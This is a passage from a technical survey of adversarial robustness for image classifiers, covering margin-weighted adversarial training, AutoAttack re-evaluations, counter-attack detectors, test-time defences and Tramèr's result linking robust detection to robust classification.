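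As in Yu and colleagues' detector, the step count is only a coarse measure of distance. With steps of 0.007 and a perturbation limit of 0.031, PGD could reach the limit in five steps, so counts from 5 to 10 are a poor measure of distance. A count of 10 is also ambiguous, because it covers both images whose label changed on the last step and images whose label never changed.

The reported gains of GAIRAT over ordinary adversarial training were large. On CIFAR-10, with a wide ResNet and perturbations of up to 0.031, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 52.0% to 57.8% for the best network saved during training, and from 46.7% to 53.8% for the final network. Accuracy on natural images fell by only about 1 percentage point.

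### Results under stronger attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied GAIRAT's logits by 10 before computing the loss that PGD maximises. This leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack on ordinary adversarial training, where robust accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. When each network is tested against the stronger version of the attack, GAIRAT is less robust than ordinary adversarial training, at 43.9% against 46.7%.

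They attributed the gap to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack although adversarial examples exist. In their account, the weighted loss biases the network, and scaling the logits restores a stronger gradient. But PGD uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so its direction probably matters more than its strength. For the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient is

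−(1 − p_y) · ∇Z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇Z_i,

where p_i is the probability of class i and y is the true class. The attack lowers the true class's logit and raises each wrong class's logit in proportion to its probability.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 2, its strongest rival 1.9 and eight other classes 1 each. The rival has only 24% of the probability assigned to wrong classes, so the attack mostly raises the logits of classes that are unlikely to win. Multiplying the logits by 10 increases the rival's share to 99.9%, and the attack then mainly raises the rival's logit. GAIRAT may produce logits this close together because it gives very little weight to images that resist the attack, and so does little to widen their logit gaps.

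Measurements in Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, fit this explanation. Under 100 steps of PGD, a GAIRAT network had a robust accuracy of 58.7% with the cross-entropy loss but 45.6% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which considers only the strongest rival class. A network given ordinary adversarial training had a higher accuracy with the Carlini-Wagner loss (53.4%) than with cross-entropy (49.4%).

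AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, avoids this problem without any tuning for a particular defence. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD with cross-entropy that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits;
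- FAB, a minimum-distance attack;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network.

In its basic form, the scale-free loss is

−( Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i ) / ( Z_first − Z_third ),

where the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the example above it equals −0.1/1, or −0.1. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −1/10, which is the same. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and for 13 of them AutoAttack's robust accuracy was over 10 percentage points below the published figure.

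When Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a GAIRAT network, it kept 40.3% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for a network given ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT's reported gain of about 6 points thus became a loss of about 8. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged weaker results under other attacks, and argued that training against one attack cannot be expected to stop all of them. That does not explain the difference, because ordinary adversarial training also uses only PGD examples and did much better under AutoAttack.

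A modified version of GAIRAT trained on Carlini-Wagner examples as well as PGD examples. It gave the Carlini-Wagner example more weight where the PGD example got less, so images that resisted PGD still influenced training. In one experiment with 500,000 extra images, this version kept its robustness, scoring 59.64% under AutoAttack compared with 59.53% for the unweighted method it was built on. The gain of 0.1 points is too small to credit to the weighting.

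### Probability margins and boundary speed

Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement for the step count because it depends on the attack's path as well as on the image. For one image, ordinary PGD stalled and never changed the label in 50 steps, while a version with momentum and adjustable step sizes succeeded at the 15th. They used the probability margin instead:

PM = p_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x′),

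where x′ is the attacked image. It ranges continuously from −1 to 1 and is negative if the attack succeeded. The weight is 1 / (1 + exp( γ · (PM − b) )), where γ sets the steepness and b the midpoint. Like the logit gap, the probability margin is not a distance.

MAIL applies these weights to both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, with very different settings. In the ordinary version (γ = 10, b = −0.5), an image that the network gets badly wrong after the attack (PM = −0.8) counts about 1,000 times as much as one it still gets right (PM = 0.2). In the TRADES version (γ = 2, b = 0), it counts only about twice as much, and the weights apply only to the penalty term, so every natural image still contributes fully.

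Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, worked with the distance itself. They defined the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin R changes during training. For L-infinity margins,

speed = ( ∇_θ G(x̂) · θ′ ) / ‖∇_x G(x̂)‖₁,

where x̂ is the nearest boundary point, G is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and θ′ is the current rate of change of the network's weights. The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the true class's lead at the boundary point. Dividing by the steepness of G converts that rate into a distance.

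They computed this speed for one update of ordinary adversarial training on each of two partly trained networks. On each network, about 29% of images with margins below 8/255 had a negative speed, meaning that the update was moving the boundary closer to them even though it used adversarial examples made from those images.

Their method, DyART, adds a cost for each small margin to the usual loss on natural images:

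h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R < r_0, and 0 otherwise.

The loss falls more steeply at small margins, so enlarging those first reduces it more. With the published settings for CIFAR-10, α = 3 and r_0 = 16/255, this effect is mild, as the slope at zero margin is only about 1.2 times the slope at 16/255. To save computation, DyART measures distance to a smoothed boundary that always lies slightly closer than the real one. On the network without earlier adversarial training, DyART reduced the share of negative speeds among the most fragile images from 29.2% to 15.3%.

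The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wang et al. and Xu et al. trained wide ResNets of slightly different depths with different recipes, so results are best compared within a column.

| Training method | PGD, Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.4% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| GAIRAT | 58.7% | 40.3% | 38.2% |
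| MAIL with ordinary training | 58.9% | 47.1% | – |
| TRADES | 54.9% | 53.4% | 54.3% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 57.4% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| MMA | – | – | 44.0% |
| DyART | – | – | 54.7% |

MAIL with ordinary training gained more than 9 points under PGD but lost 1 under AutoAttack. GAIRAT showed the same pattern with larger changes. MAIL with TRADES kept a gain of 0.5 points in its designers' test, and 2.5 on a smaller network, but scored 4 points below plain TRADES in the test by Xu and colleagues. MMA did much worse than ordinary adversarial training, and Xu and colleagues found it worse at all five budgets they tried.

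DyART has the strongest evidence of a real improvement, although that evidence comes from its designers. It led TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255 and trailed it at 12/255 and 16/255. DyART's accuracy on natural images was 85.6%, compared with 82.9% for TRADES. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, DyART had the highest accuracy at every budget, including 18.0% at 8/255, where TRADES had 16.8%.

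The two methods with extreme weights, GAIRAT and MAIL with ordinary training, were also the two whose large gains under PGD disappeared. This suggests that nearly ignoring some images distorts the loss. But the methods also differ in other ways, and no experiment here varied only the steepness of the weights and tested the results with AutoAttack.

### Why this differs from detection

An attacker facing a detector has to cause a wrong label and also pass the detector's test by imitating the statistics of natural inputs. These training methods use step counts and margins only before deployment, so the attacker has no test to pass and only has to find an input within the perturbation budget that the model mislabels. An inaccurate distance estimate may waste training effort, but it does not lead the defender to accept adversarial inputs as natural.

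AutoAttack left GAIRAT with about 40% robust accuracy, whereas adaptive attacks reduced several detectors' detection rates to zero. GAIRAT's failure may have been less severe because it still used adversarial training, even if its weights made that training worse.

The weights can nevertheless mislead whoever evaluates the network, because they shape the loss that a standard attack follows.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2025 and 2026

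RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 networks it lists for a perturbation budget of 8/255. The most robust had 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on natural images, where the best ordinary classifier had 99.5%. The entries date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard's record did not change in 2025 or the first half of 2026, though someone may have trained a better network without submitting it.

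The leading network does not use margin weighting. Bartoldson and colleagues trained its base, a very large wide ResNet, with TRADES on 500 million samples, most of them images produced by generative models. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) raised the base network's score from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining, by modifying its activation functions to suppress small variations of its features around their means. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the unmodified network first, but that network does not use margin weighting either.

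DyART reached 63.89% when Xu and colleagues added generated images. At about the same time, the equal-weight TRADES recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues later scaled up reached 70.69% with a much larger network. Because the networks differ so much in size, these figures don't show whether margin-based training would help at the top of the leaderboard. But over this period, more data and larger networks brought much bigger gains than any method of weighting examples.

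Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. They then showed three people the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people could recognise all the other attacked pictures, their average accuracy would also be about 90%. In many of the pictures people got wrong, the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look convincingly like something else.

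## From 2020: Attacking an input again to judge or correct it

Even the most robust network on RobustBench mislabels about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so a defender may still want to screen incoming inputs. One way is to attack each input and see how easily its label changes. If someone has already pushed the input just across a boundary, a tiny second push should bring it back. Counter-attack detectors therefore reject inputs whose labels change too easily, whereas Yu and colleagues' detector, which also attacked its inputs, rejected those whose labels took too many steps to change. The second attack can also suggest a correction, because the class it reaches is often the input's original class.

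### Detecting the Carlini-Wagner attack with itself

Worzyk and Kramer tried this idea in 2018, and *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) gave it a mathematical basis. The 2020 paper's detector runs a Carlini-Wagner attack on the input and flags the input if the change the attack needed is smaller than a threshold. In the flat-boundary example, the adversarial input lies just past the boundary, so a second attack would have to move it only 0.1, compared with 1.6 for the original input.

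The proof covers the L2 version of the attack with κ = 0, on a ReLU network. It has three steps:

1. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the penalty for keeping the old label is large enough, a successful first attack converges to a point x* on the decision boundary.
2. If the first attack stops within a distance ε of x*, the second attack stays within 3ε of x* until it crosses back. It therefore moves the input by at most 4ε.
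3. As the first attack runs for more steps, ε shrinks to zero, while natural images stay as far from the boundary as before. The detector's AUC therefore approaches 100%.

The second step needs further assumptions. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and the ball of radius 3ε around x* must lie inside the regions that meet at x*. The gradient must be nonzero in each of these regions, and no border between regions may run along the decision boundary. The second attack must also take small enough steps, penalise the old label strongly enough, and stop as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. Rottmann and colleagues expected the conditions on the gradients and borders to hold for almost any trained network, but they could not check their assumptions on image networks.

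An attacker who works harder to make the change small is therefore easier to detect. But the result holds only in the limit, so a defender cannot use it to work out how many steps the first attack must run before detection becomes reliable.

On a two-dimensional toy problem, detection became perfect within the 2,048 steps tested, although the first attack was still moving closer to the boundary. More steps also improved the separation on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 steps for each attack and the L2 norm for both, the AUC was 99.13% on CIFAR-10 and 96.04% on ImageNet. The highest AUC, 99.73%, came from 500 natural and 500 attacked ImageNet pictures, with a first attack that minimised the L-infinity norm and a second that minimised the number of changed pixels. The lowest, 89.23%, came from CIFAR-10 with those two attacks in reverse order.

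With one choice of threshold, the L2 detector caught 96.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 4.2% of natural ones. The L-infinity detector caught 98.4% but wrongly flagged 16.3%. (The paper's text gives much lower error counts for the L2 detector than its table does.)

The second attack also returned 99.94% of the CIFAR-10 images to their original class. The share fell to 73.32% when the first attack targeted a specific wrong class, even though these images were at least as easy to detect.

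Rottmann and colleagues did not claim that their detector was impossible to evade. They left attacks with κ above 0 to future work, but expected them to remain noticeable. There is little geometric reason to expect this for large κ, because if an attack moves an input to its mirror image across a flat boundary, attacking it again takes exactly as large a push as attacking the original.

### Counting the steps of the second attack

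*Attack as Defense* (2021) measures how many steps the second attack takes instead of how far it moves the input. Zhao, Yang and colleagues first estimated margins with CLEVER, a method based on sampled gradients, and found that natural images had larger margins than adversarial ones. But CLEVER took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card, so they looked for a faster substitute.

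They compared eight attacks as possible measuring tools. FGSM was useless because it always takes one step. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave unstable results because it keeps refining its answer after it has found one. They chose four that stop soon after they succeed:

- the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) with the L-infinity norm;
- BIM with the L2 norm;
- JSMA, which changes a few pixels by large amounts;
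- a decision-based attack, which needs only the predicted labels.

They counted steps instead of seconds because running time varies with the computer.

There are two ways to set the threshold. The first records the step counts of 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial images and classifies each new input by a vote among the 100 closest counts. The second needs only natural images. It computes the mean and standard deviation of their step counts, after a transformation that makes the distribution roughly normal, and flags an input whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. This wrongly flags about 10% of natural images. An ensemble of all four detectors accepts an input if at least two of them do.

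The table shows how well the L-infinity BIM detector separated natural from adversarial images on one CIFAR-10 network, and gives the CLEVER estimates of L2 margins for the first 100 test images.

| First attack | Estimated margin | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | – |
| FGSM | 0.274 | 71.2% |
| BIM | 0.033 | 86.4% |
| JSMA | 0.013 | 95.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0005 | 99.8% |

The detector did worse the farther an attack went past the boundary. On FGSM examples, the LID detector did better, with an AUC of 78.9%. Zhao and colleagues blamed the network, which was only 80.3% accurate and on which natural images were also easy to attack. On a second CIFAR-10 network, the AUC for FGSM rose to 89.9%.

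The BIM detector caught 93.0% of adversarial examples on that second network, with a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 26% of natural images. On ImageNet, it caught 95.2% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 10.4% of natural images. The ImageNet threshold was only two steps, which leaves very little room to distinguish inputs.

*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes a related detector that uses the direction of the second attack, rather than its length or step count. The detector checks whether this direction changes after a small random perturbation, and whether it matches the direction for a similar natural image.

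### Attackers who go deeper

One of the two ways Zhao and colleagues considered for evading their detector was to add the step count to the attacker's loss. They dismissed this as infeasible because a step count has no gradient and is slow to compute. But Tramèr and colleagues had already got past Yu and colleagues' step counts without such a gradient, using a binary search that ran the detector on each candidate.

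The other way is to raise κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, this quickly increased the number of steps that the second attack needed:

| κ of the first attack | Average L2 change | Steps of the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 17.2 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 24.5 |

The number of steps rises by about 4 for each unit of κ. The BIM detector on the second CIFAR-10 network had a threshold of 35 steps, which an attacker would reach at a κ of about 9 if the two networks behaved alike. The L2 change would then be a little over 1, or about 5 brightness levels per pixel value. A stricter limit on false positives would lower the threshold and help the attacker further.

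Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST but did not report one against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST detector caught every example up to κ = 15 and missed only about 3% at κ = 20, the highest value they tried. The average number of steps rose by about 5 for each unit of κ. At that rate it would have passed 122, the threshold of their other MNIST detector, at a κ of about 23. The test may therefore have stopped just before the defence began to fail.

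They proposed two additions to stop deeper attacks. On MNIST, they combined the detector with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input and flags pictures it reconstructs badly. The autoencoder missed 21% of examples at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20. Each detector caught the examples the other missed, so no attack succeeded. But the attacker adjusted only κ and did not try to fool the autoencoder directly.

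On CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained classifier and limited the L2 change to 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, on 21% at κ = 10 and on none at κ = 15 or above, because the attacker could no longer reach a lead that large within the limit. With the detector, the attack never succeeded on more than 3% of images. This is the most promising result for the method, and Yun and colleagues later reported a similar one for a different detector. However, each run used a single κ for all images. An attacker could choose κ separately for each image, or use PGD to look for the largest lead possible within the limit, and either might do better.

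### Using the second attack to correct the label

Like Cao and Gong, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) objected to defences that only reject inputs. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, they used a second attack to recover the label. They assume that a separate detector has already flagged the input. The method lowers the classifier's confidence in the current label until another class scores higher, then returns that class. It needs no training, and it has no threshold to set because it treats every input it receives as adversarial.

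The second attack was tested in three forms. One computes a single gradient and moves along it in up to 1,000 small steps, and the others are BIM and DeepFool. All three worked about equally well. Against seven untargeted attacks, they restored at least 91% of labels on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also restored over 97% of labels on a speech-command network.

These high rates depended on the first attacks having stopped close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, even FGSM, normally a crude attack, had stopped almost exactly on it. FGSM had changed the images by an average L2 distance of 1.14, but the single-gradient method needed a change of only 0.006 to reverse the label. The experiments included no attack with a raised κ and no PGD attack that used its whole budget to increase the wrong class's lead.

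The second attack could correct a label without reversing the first attack's change to the image. LocalSearch, an attack that uses only class probabilities, had changed CIFAR-10 images by 5.76 in directions almost at right angles to the correction, yet the method still restored 91% of their labels. This suggests that the wrong class's region often bulges into the right one's, as earlier measurements of curvature had found.

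Targeted attacks were harder to undo. Morimoto and colleagues ranked the classes by the network's scores for the original image and aimed the attacks at lower-ranked classes. The table gives the results for the single-gradient method on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the predicted labels.

| First attack | L2 change, second-ranked class | Labels restored | L2 change, fifth-ranked class | Labels restored |
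|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.06 | 95.7% | 9.18 | 12.2% |
| BIM | 0.27 | 99.7% | 0.44 | 85.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 | 99.7% | 0.27 | 87.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.43 | 99.7% | 0.66 | 86.3% |

For FGSM and the fifth-ranked class, the method restored 17.2% of labels on MNIST and 15.6% on ImageNet. Morimoto and colleagues found that a third class sometimes lay between the wrong region and the right one, and that in other cases the gradient pointed the wrong way. The FGSM changes on CIFAR-10 were visible, at about 42 brightness steps per value, but the method also failed on about one in eight of the Carlini-Wagner examples, whose changes were tiny. An attacker who knew about the correction could look for places where the nearest boundary leads to a third class. The experiments didn't test this, because they all used standard attacks that weren't adapted to the detector or the correction.

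False alarms are a bigger problem here than for a detector alone, because if the detector flags a natural image that the network had labelled correctly, the second attack runs until the label is wrong. When combined with the BIM version of Attack as Defense on ImageNet, the system correctly labelled 98% of adversarial examples but only 87.6% of natural images. At these rates, it would spoil more labels than it corrected if fewer than about one input in nine were adversarial.

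### Perturbing every input

A defender can avoid the need for a detector by applying the corrective perturbation to every input. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, did this with a method called Hedge Defense, which is meant for adversarially trained networks. It runs 20 steps of PGD to maximise the sum of the losses for all classes at once:

Σ over classes c of loss( x′ + δ, c ), with every entry of δ at most 8/255.

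Hedge Defense attacks all the classes together. The argument for it is that adversarial training makes the loss for the true class change slowly around an image, even after an attack, but doesn't do the same for the wrong class. Attacking all the classes should therefore raise the wrong class's loss most. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.2% to 72.7% and lowered accuracy on natural images by half a percentage point.

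Wu and colleagues also applied it to an ordinary network, and the results show that recovery depends strongly on where an attack stops. All attacks in the table had an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy before | After random noise | After Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB (minimum distance) | 0.04% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| DeepFool (minimum distance) | 0.8% | 74.6% | 74.7% |
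| Square Attack (stops on success) | 0.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Fixed budget, Carlini-Wagner loss | 0% | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without adversarial training, the carefully chosen perturbation was no better than random noise, and neither recovered a single PGD example.

Wu and colleagues reported that Hedge Defense survived several attacks designed against it. For their main tests, however, they generated the adversarial examples on the unprotected network, arguing that including the defence weakened the attacks. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that a careful attacker can include it effectively. They shortened the defence to five steps while computing the attack, replaced its backward pass with a simple approximation (BPDA), and averaged over four random starts (EOT). They tested the resulting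 images against the full 20-step defence. One network was 61.0% accurate with the defence and 63.0% without it. On two other networks, Hedge Defense made almost no difference.

They also explained why AutoAttack had looked weaker than plain PGD against Hedge Defense. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network, it returns the original image by default. It often fails on a robust network, so many of the supposedly attacked images were clean.

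Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that adapt to each input at the time of use, most of which perturb the input. One of these, the anti-adversary, raises the network's confidence in whichever class it already predicts. This should leave the decision unchanged, so any apparent benefit comes from giving the attacker less informative gradients. Three others each lower a different number:

- the score of a network trained to recognise adversarial images;
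- a contrastive loss, which is low when altered copies of a picture have similar features;
- the disagreement between the predictions for two altered copies.

The table compares the robust accuracies that the designers reported with the new measurements, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| What the defence does to the input | Reported | Re-measured | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
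| Attacks all classes (Hedge Defense) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence (anti-adversary) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Lowers a recognition network's score | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Lowers a contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Lowers disagreement between copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Three of these five defences made a robust network slightly or clearly worse. The anti-adversary had no effect on an attack that used only predicted labels. The last defence added a few points to a network with no robustness of its own. The measurements used about 1,000 images, so some of the differences of a point or two could be noise, but there is no sign of the gains the designers claimed.

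### When adversarial images are the stable ones

A more recent defence relies on the opposite signal. CLIP is a model that classifies pictures by matching them with written descriptions. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added small random noise n to natural and PGD-attacked pictures and measured how far the model's internal features f moved:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

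The features of attacked pictures moved unusually little under noise of up to 1 or 4 brightness steps and became fragile only under stronger noise. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". Feinman and colleagues had seen something similar on CIFAR-10 with an attack that continued past the boundary. A detector that looked for fragile inputs would have rejected natural pictures before attacked ones.

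Their defence computes τ once. If τ is at least 0.2, it adds only the random noise and classifies the picture. Otherwise it runs two steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, to push the features as far as possible from where they started, which requires no label. It then combines the perturbations from the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classifies the result. Xing and colleagues reported consistent gains over earlier test-time defences across 16 datasets, with little loss on natural pictures.

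The evidence comes from attacks that maximise CLIP's classification loss. An attacker who targeted an ordinary value of τ might avoid the two-step response, much as logit matching evaded the log-odds test.

### Running costs

A second attack requires gradients as well as predictions, and most of these methods run one on every input. The table lists the main computation each method requires.

| Method | Work for each input | Inputs affected |
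|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner counter-attack | 1,000 attack steps, repeated while searching for the penalty weight | All |
| Attack as Defense with BIM | On average 65 queries for a natural CIFAR-10 image, 4 on ImageNet | All |
| Attack as Defense with the label-only attack | On average 744 queries on CIFAR-10, 451 on ImageNet | All |
| Label correction with one gradient | 1 gradient and up to 1,000 predictions | Flagged inputs |
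| Hedge Defense | 21 forward and 20 backward passes | All |
| CLIP counterattack | A noise check, then 2 attack steps if τ is low | All for the check |

Attack as Defense needs more queries for natural images than for adversarial ones, which took only 14 BIM queries on average on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that the defender can stop the attack as soon as the query count passes the threshold, because the input will be accepted anyway. With a threshold of 35, this would roughly halve the average number of queries for a natural CIFAR-10 image without changing any decision.

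## From 2021: Why detectors keep failing against informed attackers

Researchers broke each of the detectors described so far with an attack tailored to it. In 2021, Tramèr proved that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. This result gives a general reason to expect new detectors to fail too, which a series of individual failures does not.

He introduced the result with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Defence B can also reject inputs, and for 90% of images it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within 8/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would have doubted the claim about defence A. Anyone who has defence B can build defence A from it, but the claim about B is harder to judge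 because many people assume that detecting an attack is easier than classifying the altered image correctly.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Let D be a classifier that can also reject. D is robust at distance ε on a natural image x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either returns y or rejects. Requiring the correct label for x excludes a detector that rejects everything.

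A new classifier C uses D as follows, given an input x̂ that an attacker may have altered:

1. Run D on x̂. If D returns a label, return the same label.
2. If D rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and return the label D gives it.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

Suppose D is robust at distance ε on x, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If D accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x. The search might find some other input x′ instead, but then

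distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so D's label for x′ must also be y. C is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where D is robust at ε, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as D's at ε. C is also at least as accurate as D on natural images, since it copies D whenever D accepts.

In an example with a budget of 8/255, one pixel value starts at 100. The attacker raises it by 4 steps to 104, and D rejects the picture. C then searches the pictures in which this value lies between 100 and 108 and every other value lies in a similar range. The original 100 is in that range, and no value in the range differs from it by more than 8. D is robust out to 8 steps, so any picture it accepts there gets the right label.

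Engineers who design error-correcting codes use the same argument. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, because the receiver can replace a garbled message with the nearest valid one.

The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input if the classifier labels some point within ε/2 of it differently. If an attacker moves x by ε, the halfway point is within ε/2 of both x and the altered input. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector accepts the altered input only if the classifier labels that input correctly too.

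This reverse detector is a threshold on the margin. In the flat-boundary example, where the original input had a margin of 1.6, rejecting every input with a smaller margin stops all attacks with an L2 budget below 3.2. At 3.2, twice the margin, the attacker reaches the mirror image and the detector fails. The theorem has the same factor of two.

Such a detector achieves robustness but also produces false positives, because it rejects natural images that lie too close to a boundary. The leading RobustBench network labels 93.6% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it would be robust on about 75% of images at 16/255, but would reject roughly 18% of natural images that the network labels correctly.

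### What the theorem does and does not forbid

Nobody could run C in practice, because changing each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values by up to 4 steps gives as many as 9 to the power of 3,072 pictures to search. Gradient descent could search this set approximately, but it might miss the inputs that D accepts, so the proof would no longer apply.

A specific recipe for a robust classifier would be surprising if it needed no more training data than D, only more computation when classifying. The mere existence of a robust classifier would not be surprising, since people easily recognise slightly altered pictures. Tramèr argued that researchers know of no way to turn such computation into robustness. Adversarial training had already reached 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and fell short only on new ones, which suggests that robust classifiers need more training data. Croce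 and colleagues' 2022 re-evaluation of test-time defences supports this view, since several of the defences made robust networks much slower without making them more robust.

This part of the argument depends on what researchers currently know how to do. The theorem does not rule out robust detectors, and it allows a detector to handle about twice the perturbation budget of the best classifier. If extra computation at inference time greatly improved robustness, a slow classifier could be very robust while every fast one remained weak, and an efficient robust detector would be less surprising.

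The proof also needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made in sequence never move an input farther than the sum of their sizes. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, which lacks this property, so the theorem does not cover stickers. The theorem also does not apply to an attacker who tries only a few standard methods, because it defines robustness as withstanding every input within the budget.

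Some known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. Other researchers have proved, for example, that for certain tasks high accuracy on natural inputs forces low robust accuracy, however much computation the classifier uses. If such a limit holds for classifiers at distance ε, it holds for detectors at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but its theorem gives 2ε.) Limits that apply only to fast classifiers do not carry over, because C is so slow.

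### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims of 14 detectors. Few of those papers reported robust accuracy directly, so for the others he estimated it from

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on natural images).

In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector that had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and had 5% error on natural images. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This method tends to understate what a paper claims, because it can count the same image twice.

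He then compared each claim with the accuracy of a strong robust classifier at half the budget. The table shows eight of these comparisons, including those for the detectors that Miller et al. and Jha et al. published in 2019.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
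| Density and dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L-infinity of 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Noise and step counts (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L-infinity of 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

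The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. One claim was plainly impossible because Raghuram and colleagues had allowed an L2 budget of 8.9 on MNIST, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace one digit with another.

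Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the result as if it covered all attacks. This is probably the main reason their numbers were too high.

Tramèr described the 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. Most are, but the one implied by Yu and colleagues' detector exceeded the benchmark by only 2 points, and the one implied by the density detector by 7. Passing the audit also doesn't show that a detector is robust. The log-odds test passed, although logit matching had already defeated it completely. Failing the audit is therefore a reason to doubt a claim, but detectors that pass still need to be tested with a strong adaptive attack.

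Certified defences offer a check that does not depend on the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier kept 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) kept 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier kept 33% and the detector 32%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts, though Tramèr gave them less weight because unlimited computation can always certify more.

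### Why adding a detector penalty can fail

Some designers did attack their own detectors and still reported high detection rates. Usually they had given the attacker a single objective that added the two goals together:

L(x′) + λ · g(x′),

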